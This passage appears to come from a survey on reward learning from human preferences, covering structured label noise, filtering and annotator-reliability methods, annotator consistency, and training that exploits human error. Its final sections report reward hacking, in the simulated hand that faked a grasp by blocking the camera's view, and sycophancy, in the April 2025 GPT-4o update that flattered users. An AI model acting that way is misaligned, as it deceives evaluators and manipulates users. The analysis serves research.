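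*Residual Reward Models* proposes starting from a rough reward function written by an engineer and using the comparisons to learn a correction. With this method, the arm succeeded 99% of the time at a 10% error rate and 46% at 15%. Much of the goal then comes from the engineer, so these results are not evidence that the comparisons conveyed it better. The comparisons still mattered, because the arm learned the task even when the researchers reversed the sign of the engineer's reward function.

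### Errors that depend on the clips

The mistaken teacher is as likely to confuse a tidy kitchen with a flooded one as to confuse two nearly identical stacks of plates. Li and colleagues instead let the error rate depend on the pair. They write $N$ for the probability that the teacher reverses its answer on a given pair. If $T_o$ is the probability that an error-free teacher picks clip 1, the non-expert teacher picks it with probability

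$$T_n = T_o\,(1-N) + (1-T_o)\,N$$

If $N$ is the same for every pair, the error is random. If it varies with the features of the clips, Li and colleagues call it feature-dependent noise. Suppose a tenth of all pairs differ only in how the robot stacks the plates, and the owner errs on 60% of these but on 5% of the rest. Her overall error rate is only 10.5%, but the robot learns the wrong way to stack plates.

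Li and colleagues programmed several versions. In the *similarity* variant, the teacher errs more often on clips that resemble each other. With $d$ as the distance between the recorded states and actions of the two clips, one formula is

$$N = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

At a distance of 3, the teacher is wrong 11% of the time, and at a distance of 1 or less it is always wrong. A second version measures the distance after a neural network has compressed each clip into a short list of numbers.

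The *magnitude* variant concerns a feature that makes behaviour hard to interpret. For the walking and running robots, this feature is joint torque, since large torques can make a movement look unstable. The teacher reverses its answers on pairs of clips that differ greatly in torque. The published formula doesn't quite match the definition, which requires a pair to have the same error rate in either order. Under the formula, swapping the two clips changes the rate.

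In the *margin* variant, the teacher errs on the pairs for which the agent's reward model predicts nearly equal returns. The set of such pairs changes as the reward model learns. The researchers also combined margin errors with each of the other kinds.

These teachers are in one respect harder to learn from than a confused person. Someone who can't tell two clips apart guesses and is right half the time, so her answers cancel out. The margin teacher gets every such pair wrong, so its answers consistently point away from the goal. A person who guesses would have to be confused by 20% of the pairs to reach the same overall error rate of 10%.

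### Filtering out suspicious labels

Some algorithms try to find and correct wrong labels. Li and colleagues used RIME (Cheng et al., 2024), which had worked well with up to 30% random errors. RIME compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that are close to the prediction and treats those that are far from it as mistakes, which it can reverse. It measures the difference with a KL divergence, which for a definite label equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that label.

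Suppose the reward model gives a 95% probability that the owner will prefer the clip with the clean table. If she picks that clip, the divergence is −ln 0.95, or 0.05. If she presses the wrong key, the divergence is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, and the mistake is easy to spot. For two similar stacks of plates, the predicted probability may be only 55%. A right answer then has a divergence of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.8, so no threshold separates right answers from wrong ones well. Errors in the margin variant fall on exactly this kind of pair.

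The filter can also miss errors that the reward model has learned. If nearly all labels favour the cleaning fluid that slowly dissolves the varnish, the reward model will predict that people prefer the fluid, and those labels will look trustworthy. A label from the one person who has seen the damage will look like a mistake, and the filter may reverse it.

The table shows the final returns of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, when trained with RIME and with PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm that has no filter. The highest possible return is 1,000.

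| Which labels are wrong | RIME: 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | PEBBLE: 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 | 635 | 584 | 466 | 234 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 | 435 | 539 | 399 | 231 |
| Large torque differences | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 | 600 | 534 | 307 | 135 |
| Small predicted margin | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 | 673 | 488 | 322 | 188 |
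| Similar clips and small margin | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 | 672 | 634 | 514 | 280 |

With 40% of labels wrong, an agent trained with RIME still learned to run fairly well if the errors were random, but not at all if they fell on pairs with a small margin. PEBBLE did better than RIME in the last two rows of the table at every error rate. A filter can add errors by reversing correct labels, whereas PEBBLE leaves them unchanged. Each figure is an average of five runs that often differed by a hundred points or more, so the smaller gaps mean little.

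RIME's filter seems to have hurt on the half-cheetah but helped on the other two robots. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three algorithms that have no filter: PEBBLE; RUNE, which explores where the reward model is uncertain; and SURF, which adds labels based on the reward model. They conclude that algorithms without a filter can do better in most settings, and report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases for the half-cheetah, 63% for a two-legged walker and 56% for a four-legged robot. Their published tables don't match these percentages. RIME has the highest average return in 6 of 32 settings for the half-cheetah, 16 of 32 for the walker and 23 of 32 for the four-legged robot. If all four algorithms were equally good, RIME would come first in about 8 of the 32 settings for each robot.

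Structured errors were not always worse than random ones either. With RIME, they led to a lower return than the same share of random errors in 65 of 96 comparisons. But when 40% of labels were wrong, the walker reached an average return of 360 if the errors fell on similar clips and 120 if they were random. Similar clips usually have similar returns, so getting their order wrong does little harm. Errors that depended on torque also often did less damage than random ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can learn to recognise these errors because they share a visible feature.

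The same thing happened when Li and colleagues used vision-language models, which interpret images, as teachers. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, a small model answered 46% of the comparisons wrongly, but the agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 with random errors at the same rate. Most of the wrong answers were on pairs where the poles were at nearly the same angle, so the reward model could still learn that an upright pole is better than a fallen one. A larger model that erred on only 7% of pairs did worse than random errors at that rate (−158 against −22), but this result comes from a single run.

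A project that knows what its annotators find difficult can discard the labels most likely to be wrong. In another test with the walker, the teacher made its mistakes on similar clips, and the researchers gave the software this information. The software then ignored the share of labels most likely to be wrong and did better than RIME alone at every error rate. At error rates of 30% and 40%, even discarding half of all labels helped. With human annotators, a "can't tell" button might bring some of the same benefit if they notice when they are unsure.

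### Learning which teachers to trust

A filter judges each label separately, but some errors depend on who is answering. One annotator may be careful, another may press keys at random, and a third may have misread the instructions and always pick the worse clip. Hosseini and colleagues propose a method, TriTrust-PBRL, that learns a number $\alpha_k$ for each teacher $k$ along with the reward function:

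$$P_k(\text{clip 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate reliability $\alpha_k$ for each teacher, which can be negative. If the returns differ by 2, a teacher with $\alpha_k = 1$ picks the better clip 88% of the time, one with $\alpha_k = 0$ half the time, and one with $\alpha_k = -1$ only 12% of the time. The software ignores the second teacher's answers and reverses the third one's, which makes them useful. During training, $\alpha_k$ rises if a teacher's answers agree with the current reward model and falls if they don't.

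The formula has the flaw that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Reversing the sign of the reward function and of every $\alpha_k$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The same labels could therefore come from three reliable teachers and one who answers backwards, or from one reliable teacher and three who answer backwards. Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by starting with equal trust in every teacher and a reward function of zero, which makes the first step of training effectively a vote. This works only if the reliable teachers outnumber those who answer backwards.

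The simulations tested the assumption directly, with 200 runs for each mix of teachers. The software found the right direction in every run with three reliable teachers and one who answered backwards, but in none with one reliable teacher and three who answered backwards. Across all 66 possible mixes of ten teachers, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered backward ones, and about half the time when the two groups were equal. Teachers who answered at random made little difference unless the vote was close. The results also depended on how training started. When the software began with a large random reward function instead of zero, it found the right direction in only 36% of the runs with three reliable teachers and one backward one.

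The researchers then trained agents with four teachers, one of whom always answered backwards. In a task where a simulated arm sweeps an object into a hole, the new method succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE barely learned. On the half-cheetah, the new method reached a return of about 800, while the other algorithms that learned from comparisons reached at most 570. A teacher who is always wrong conveys more information than one who guesses. In a test with five teachers and only 500 labels, the walker did better with two reliable, two random and one backward teacher than with two reliable and three random ones (533 against 263).

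In these comparisons, most of each agent's teachers were reliable. How often that would be true in a real project depends on why people answer backwards. Suppose each annotator independently has a 20% chance of misreading the instructions and answering backwards, and is otherwise reliable. Most annotators will then be reliable in 82% of groups of four and 97% of groups of ten. But if the instructions are ambiguous, most annotators may misread them in the same way, and recruiting more won't help. A few test questions with known answers could show which answers are backwards without relying on a majority. Hosseini and colleagues mention such outside reference points as future work.

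The method also assumes that a person is equally reliable on every pair, so it can't correct someone who errs only on clips with cleaning fluid. In simulations where one teacher answered backwards only some of the time, the software gave that teacher little weight instead of reversing the answers. The method can't determine whether a person who consistently disagrees with the others is mistaken, either. If three members of a family want the robot to vacuum in the evening and the fourth wants it to wait until morning, the software may learn a negative $\alpha_k$ for the fourth. It would then count her answers as votes for the evening, whereas standard RLHF would just outvote her.

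### When human labels contradict the reference reward

A simulated teacher's label is wrong by definition if it contradicts the reward function, but it is less clear whether a person's label is wrong when it does so. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human labels from two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. They found that 60% of the labels in one dataset and 55% in the other contradicted the benchmark's reward function, and treated these contradictions as noise.

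Random mistakes alone can't push the expected rate of disagreement above 50%, since someone who guesses blindly agrees with the reward function half the time. But the human data consist of only 100 labelled pairs, and 100 coin tosses split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 6% of the time. The two percentages are therefore compatible with labels unrelated to the reward function, and also with a modest tendency to prefer behaviour with lower reward.

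Policies trained on these labels with Yang and colleagues' method still scored 70 and 89 on the benchmark's reward function. This is surprising because, in their simulations with a four-legged robot, every method they tested did worse as the error rate approached 50%. The labels might contain useful information that a count of contradictions misses, or the policies may have learned mainly from the many unlabelled recordings that the method also uses. Retraining with randomly shuffled labels would show which explanation is right.

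The contradictions may be human errors, since the fingers move quickly and a viewer may not see whether the pen ends up at exactly the right angle. Or the reward function may not match what people want. If it counted only the pen's position and angle, for example, a person could reasonably prefer a steadier grip that left the pen slightly farther from the target.

In *Residual Reward Models*, the researchers gave their five volunteers each clip's return only as a rough guide, reasoning that people don't judge clips by return alone. That claim fits the second interpretation, but they present it as a reason for the design, not as a result. They also asked the volunteers to avoid ties, and a person with no preference who has to choose will pick the clip with the lower return half the time. A label that contradicts the return could therefore reflect a real preference or a guess.

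To tell mistakes from a different goal, researchers could first show the disputed pairs to more people. Suppose everyone wants what the reward function measures but randomly picks the wrong clip 30% of the time. About fourteen of twenty people would then pick the higher-scoring clip. If sixteen pick the lower-scoring one, random mistakes are almost certainly not the reason, though those sixteen may all have overlooked the same thing.

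The next step would be to give people the information they might have missed, by slowing the clip down, marking the pen's target angle or showing what happened afterwards. People should then change their answers if they had overlooked something, but not if they want something else. The researchers could also ask a separate group to judge strictly by the reward function. If this group's answers match it, people can see what it measures, and the original contradictions probably reflect a different goal. Finally, new judges with the same extra information could compare an agent trained on the human labels with one trained on the reward function, without knowing which is which.

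The result would also show how to build a better simulated teacher for the task. If people misjudge the pen's angle, researchers can program a teacher that makes the same mistake. If people care about the grip instead, the simulation has the wrong reward function, and adjusting the error rate of its teachers won't make them resemble people.

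## What collected preference labels show about consistency

Chatbot training is the largest use of RLHF. Annotators either pick the better of two answers to a question or score each answer on a scale. Researchers have no reference reward function for determining which answer is right, so they mostly check whether the labels agree with one another.

### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rates of 63% to 77% that Casper and colleagues report from OpenAI's and Anthropic's early language-model papers look better than they are, because two annotators who toss coins between two options agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

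$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If two answers are equally common, 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the early papers' range becomes 0.26 to 0.54. Two people would agree 70% of the time if they shared a firm view on 40% of the pairs and each tossed a coin for the other 60%.

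The same rate of agreement is stronger evidence of consistency when annotators have more options. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs under a detailed protocol with four possible answers. All three chose the same answer for 70 pairs. If they had chosen at random among four equally likely answers, they would have all agreed on about six. Pairwise kappa between annotators was between 0.67 and 0.77, and the researchers conclude that the protocol made the question decidable rather than a matter of taste.

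Raw agreement between annotators means less when one answer is much more common than the others. *PairPref* (2026) reports a case in which two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgements, but kappa was −0.01. Both gave the same common answer almost every time, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. Their agreement doesn't show whether they would recognise the same exceptions.

For larger groups and for rating scales, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured it for 14 tasks in which people looked for a given concept in texts. Alpha was below 0.4 in half of the tasks. These were not preference labels, so low agreement isn't limited to questions of taste.

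### The same person on another day

When two annotators disagree, they may want different things, or one of them might have answered differently on another day. Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking the same person twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators some pairs twice and tying their pay to how often their two answers match. In its analysis, this is often a better check than comparing annotators with an expert, particularly on close pairs, where a careful annotator and an expert may well differ. Under the same analysis, a diligent annotator should rarely contradict herself.

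That expectation looks optimistic for personal preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people recruited online compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of these people judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same choice three days later |
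|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

These participants agreed with their own earlier answers about as often as different people agreed with each other in the early papers. Some of the 24 changes may not be full reversals, since participants could also answer "about the same". With so few pairs, the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance.

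Leaving ties aside, two different kinds of people would give the same answer to a repeated pair 68% of the time. One goes against her usual preference on a random 20% of occasions, whatever the pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The other has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. More labels would reveal all of the first person's preferences, but the second person has no preference to reveal on most pairs.

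People can be much more consistent when judging something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the first. This test is lenient, but random ratings would pass it only about half the time. Different annotators' ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Each annotator apparently had a stable idea of what counts as similar in meaning, but these ideas differed from person to person.

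Preference labels can be consistent on average even when individual annotators are not. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that placed advertisements in different ways. The researchers repeatedly split the labels into random halves and estimated the preferred placements from each half. The reliability of the estimates was about 0.97, where 1 would mean that the halves always matched. A reward model trained on such labels would be repeatable but might not be faithful, because, as the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes, annotators can all agree and still be wrong.

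### From no attitude to a genuine preference

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They start from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random answers on several issues. People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

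Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. In each example, one person scored the same chatbot reply more than once on a scale up to 100.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Discard it or give it little weight |
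| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Ask a better question |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the reply, the scale or the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps a half-formed one | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Train on it |

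Repeating questions to each annotator can't reveal whether different annotators are judging the same thing. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can still answer with perfect consistency.

The evidence comes from two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants did not have to be novices, and 28% called themselves very familiar with language models. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from 100 Americans of how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests because they wanted to study disagreement. The PluriHarms ratings are not preference labels in the usual sense,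 because people rated requests rather than replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, using software that measures how close two texts are in meaning. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
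| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The two PRISM percentages are hard to reconcile. In an appendix, the researchers report that 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent. That is close to the median annotator's figure, but they don't explain how these pairs relate to the 683.

### Similar items and repeated items

A gap of 15 points shows inconsistency only if the two items deserve the same rating. In PRISM, up to four models answer a person's opening question, so people often rate different replies to the same question. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 71 involved replies that were not identical, so those gaps may reflect differences in quality, which the slider is meant to record.

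Of the 44 pairs in which the question, reply and model were all the same, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. They examined only pairs with a large gap, so their results don't show how often people contradict themselves about identical replies.

The classification also relies on the researchers' judgement of what a person could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM normally shows replies side by side, so a person may have scored the same greeting low beside a warmer one and high beside a clumsy one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a 100-point slider is more demanding than a simple choice and adds noise to each person's ratings.

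In PluriHarms, the 673 similar pairs come from only seven pairs of requests. For four of the seven, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one request more harmful than the other. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps on its pupils is more intrusive than asking how it records grades. When they later analysed these four pairs separately, they expected a gap of more than 15 points in the right direction, and found such a gap in about 106 cases. The earlier count of 240 inconsistencies includes those cases.

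The other three pairs are a fairer test, because a researcher judged that both requests in each pair asked for the same thing. Ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its output while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first request was rated 15 points higher on average, so adding more annotators would not have removed the effect. However, only one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between them.

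### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. For this analysis they did not use the 15-point gap. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

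$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random set of the person's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. When the researchers divided the annotators at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average.

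That figure is the difference between the two halves, not the effect of filtering. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by half the difference, or about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure also needs correcting. In the detailed results, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with panels from the whole group, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 requests, or 11% if the simulation covered all 150. Panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11 requests, which may overlap with the 17. The two numbers add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, which may be the source of the published figure. Panels from any random half of the annotators would also reverse some verdicts, especially on borderline requests, but the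 researchers don't report how many.

A high ratio may reflect differences between requests rather than a fault in the annotator. Li, Mire and colleagues wrote versions of each request that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a theme can contain both an academic question about self-harm and a request for methods. Suppose one annotator rates five requests on this theme 90, 90, 95, 100 and 95, and another rates them 10, 20, 60, 95 and 100. If their ratings vary equally across all 150 requests, the second annotator has a much higher ratio, though she may only be distinguishing between the requests. Her average is also lower (57 compared with 94). Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come from how the ratio is calculated.

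Filtering by this ratio could remove a point of view along with the noise. A chatbot trained on the remaining ratings would treat more requests as harmful and probably refuse more of them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and personality barely predicted the ratio, so the people removed would not belong to an obvious social group, but they could still share a view about which requests count as harmful. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Asking the same people to rate the same requests again would be a better test of consistency, because the annotator who distinguishes carefully would pass it.

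### Confident answers, factual errors and expert judges

Consistent preference labels can still reward the wrong qualities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of 900 texts and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

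The researchers then used hidden instructions to make language models answer more or less assertively, and marked the errors in 300 examples of each type themselves. Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers, and missed more in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). This doesn't prove that people reward confidence for its own sake, since better answers may also sound more confident.

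Ordinary quality checks would have missed this problem. In the first experiment, annotators agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure). More than 97% of the time, they also gave lower ratings to answers that belonged to a different question, so most were paying attention. But they also marked these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. They seem to have formed a general impression first and then found faults to match it. An agent trained on such labels has an incentive to sound confident, just as one trained on its users' ratings may learn to flatter them.

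Length can have a similar effect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) cites earlier evidence that annotators generally favour longer answers, but finds that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. A reward model that always scores longer answers higher would match the overall tendency but contradict the preferences of many annotators. Kirk and colleagues told their models to limit replies to 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

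Hosking and colleagues' comparison suggests that people who check carefully catch errors that crowdworkers miss. It is weak evidence about expertise itself, because the "experts" were the researchers, who knew what they were testing and concede they were not strictly unbiased. The time they spent checking may have mattered as much as their knowledge. Some judgements clearly need knowledge. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that lay annotators may be unable to tell how dangerous a technical answer about a reactor is.

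For other judgements, the user is the expert. An outside expert could check a chatbot's answers for mistakes but would have to ask the user whether she wanted it to mention her job. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model that saw the same answers as the participants, along with the stored facts about them, predicted their strong preferences only 60% of the time. The model chose the personalised answer much more often than the participants did. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer in 39% of comparisons and the impersonal one in 42%, and called the rest a tie.

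### When disagreement is information

Li, Mire and colleagues treat disagreement about harm as information about people's values, and object to averaging it away. To test this, they gave a language model 100 of a person's ratings and had it predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. If individual ratings were only noise, a person's own ratings would not have produced better predictions.

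Part of the improvement may come from how people use the scale, because someone who rates everything high is easy to predict from her own ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Ghafouri and colleagues' ratio also supports the idea that most people's ratings contain information, since the ratings varied less on average within a theme than in random sets.

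*Diverging Preferences* reaches a similar conclusion from comparisons. It examines 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and traces many of them to length, format, personal taste, and when and how a chatbot should refuse. If one annotator prefers a short answer and another prefers a long one, both can be reporting their preferences accurately.

Which view is correct affects what the agent learns. Suppose 60% of labels favour a long answer over a short one. A reward model fitted to these labels will prefer the long answer in all three cases below.

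- Everyone slightly prefers the long answer but chooses it only 60% of the time. The learned goal is then right for everyone, and more labels make it more certain.
- Six people in ten always want the long answer and the other four always want the short one. The learned goal is wrong for the four, and pooling also hides how much each group cares. A separate reward model for each person, or a setting for length, would serve them better.
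- Nobody cares about length, but the instructions ask for the more "thorough" answer and the long one looks thorough. The learned goal then comes from whoever wrote the instructions, and asking for the "clearer" answer might reverse it.

Asking everyone the same question again would identify the second case, in which people give the same answer every time. In the other two, a person who chooses the long answer 60% of the time would repeat her choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Rewording the question would then separate the first case from the third. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating items would add 5% to 10% to the cost of an annotation project, and that also rewording others would bring the total increase to 15% to 25%.

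## Systems that learn from their users, and training that exploits human error

Training searches for the behaviour that scores highest, so an agent can end up mostly doing something that people overrate, even if nearly all their labels are right.

### A grasp that only looked right

In experiments that OpenAI and DeepMind ran in 2017, a simulated robot hand moved into the evaluators' line of sight instead of towards the object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

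The robot could learn the false grasp without knowing anything about cameras or evaluators. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, so in some clips the hand happens to cover the object on the screen. An evaluator who can't judge depth mistakes this for progress and prefers those clips, so the reward model learns to score them highly. Covering the object is also easier than grasping it, since the hand can be at any distance from the camera as long as it is in the right direction, so the agent is likely to find the false grasp first. After that, most new clips show it, and the evaluator has hardly any real grasps to choose.

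Training can select for errors even when people have no bias towards any kind of behaviour. Suppose the household robot can clean the kitchen in a thousand ways, and the owner's rating of each is its true value plus an error that stays the same however often she rates it. If values and errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected value of a behaviour with rating $r$ is

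$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value}\mid r] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\; r$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the spread of the true values, $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors, and everything counts from an average of zero. If both spreads are 1 point, the highest of the thousand ratings will be about 4.6, but the behaviour that earned it will be worth only about 2.3. The owner's average error over all thousand behaviours is zero, but on the one that training selects it is 2.3 points. If her errors spread twice as widely as the values, only a fifth of the winning rating is real.

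The owner in this example still gets a cleaner kitchen than before. She ends up worse off if whatever raises the rating also lowers the value, as with the cleaning fluid that improves the shine but dissolves the varnish.

The endless rallies from the same project had a different cause. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that once people stop giving feedback, the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations that nobody has judged. Evaluators could have voted against the rallies if they had seen them, but they vote for the false grasp whenever they see it.

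### Cobot and its 254 trainers

Paid evaluators answer the questions they receive, whereas users of a product give feedback only when they feel like it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues encountered this in 2000 with Cobot, a software agent in the text-only online world LambdaMOO. The agent spent most of its time in a public room with five to twenty people, and *Cobot* describes what happened when the researchers let those people train it.

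Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two people, comment on the mood of the room, raise a topic in one of four ways, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a word game that people join if they agree with a phrase. Anyone could reward or punish Cobot with a typed command. It also counted gestures that people already used, such as hugging or spanking it, as weaker signals. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was present, which kept a few enthusiastic trainers from deciding its behaviour for everyone.

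In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 3,171 (5%) received feedback. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer, while one, User M, gave it 594 times. Some of the feedback was misdirected because Cobot also answered questions, and when people rewarded an answer, the software credited the reward to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken last.

For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing, and its policy stayed close to random. For User M, it learned to pick a roll call 99% of the time, versus 22% by chance. For User S, who gave feedback 69 times, it learned to comment on the room 38% of the time, versus 11% by chance. When either of them was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that person had rewarded.

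The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months, which by itself would suggest that training had failed. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations: people grew bored with things that had amused them at first, and satisfied people stopped giving feedback. The behavior of Users M and S supports the second explanation, since both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot was doing what they had rewarded. But users who lose interest also stop giving feedback, so the records can't show how many of the others were satisfied.

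Cobot had little opportunity to exploit its users' mistakes, because the researchers had chosen all nine of its actions to suit the community. A chatbot can write any text, so training searches through far more behaviours.

### Why chatbot users give so little feedback

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which fewer than 4% contained feedback. Much of that feedback was vague, such as the single word "wrong". To find out why, the researchers interviewed 11 people who regularly used chatbots for complex tasks and five who had little experience doing so. They identified four barriers, each involving both the chatbot and the user.

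| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal in a long conversation | Starts a new chat or finishes the task herself |
| Verifiability | Makes up facts or sources | Checks the answer superficially or not at all |
| Communication | Apologises and repeats the mistake without asking what was wrong | Struggles to put the problem into words |
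| Informativeness | Leaves out part of the request or makes changes nobody asked for | Writes "try again" without saying what to change |

Most inexperienced participants did not know they could give a chatbot feedback. Experienced ones often accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves because this was quicker. Such users may look the same as satisfied ones in the chatbot's records.

The few people who give feedback may also have different opinions from those who don't. Suppose a thousand people receive a flattering answer. A hundred are delighted, and half press thumbs-up. Four hundred are mildly annoyed, and one in twenty presses thumbs-down. The company sees 50 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 71%, although four times as many people were annoyed as delighted.

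Sharma and colleagues also tested an interface, FeedbackGPT, that lets people comment on a highlighted passage, undo a step, compare two versions, or work out with the chatbot what they want to change. Twenty people wrote one text with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of their feedback referred to the goal, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% specified what to change, compared with 66%. But the feedback was not significantly clearer, and people rated their productivity and the finished texts about the same. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of finding the right feedback was still on them.

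The participants already knew how to use chatbots, and the researchers recruited them through technology companies and universities. Sharma and colleagues suggest training models on such detailed comments, but they did not do so themselves. The experiment therefore shows that an interface can improve feedback, but not that a chatbot learns a better goal from that feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

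Companies have good reasons to train on user feedback despite these problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that this feedback costs nothing to collect, allows continuous training and fits a company's interest in keeping users satisfied. They add that some developers already retrain chatbots on data from conversations with users.

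On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

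OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals. These signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The weights on these signals determine which answers training reinforces. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model uses memory and added newer training data.

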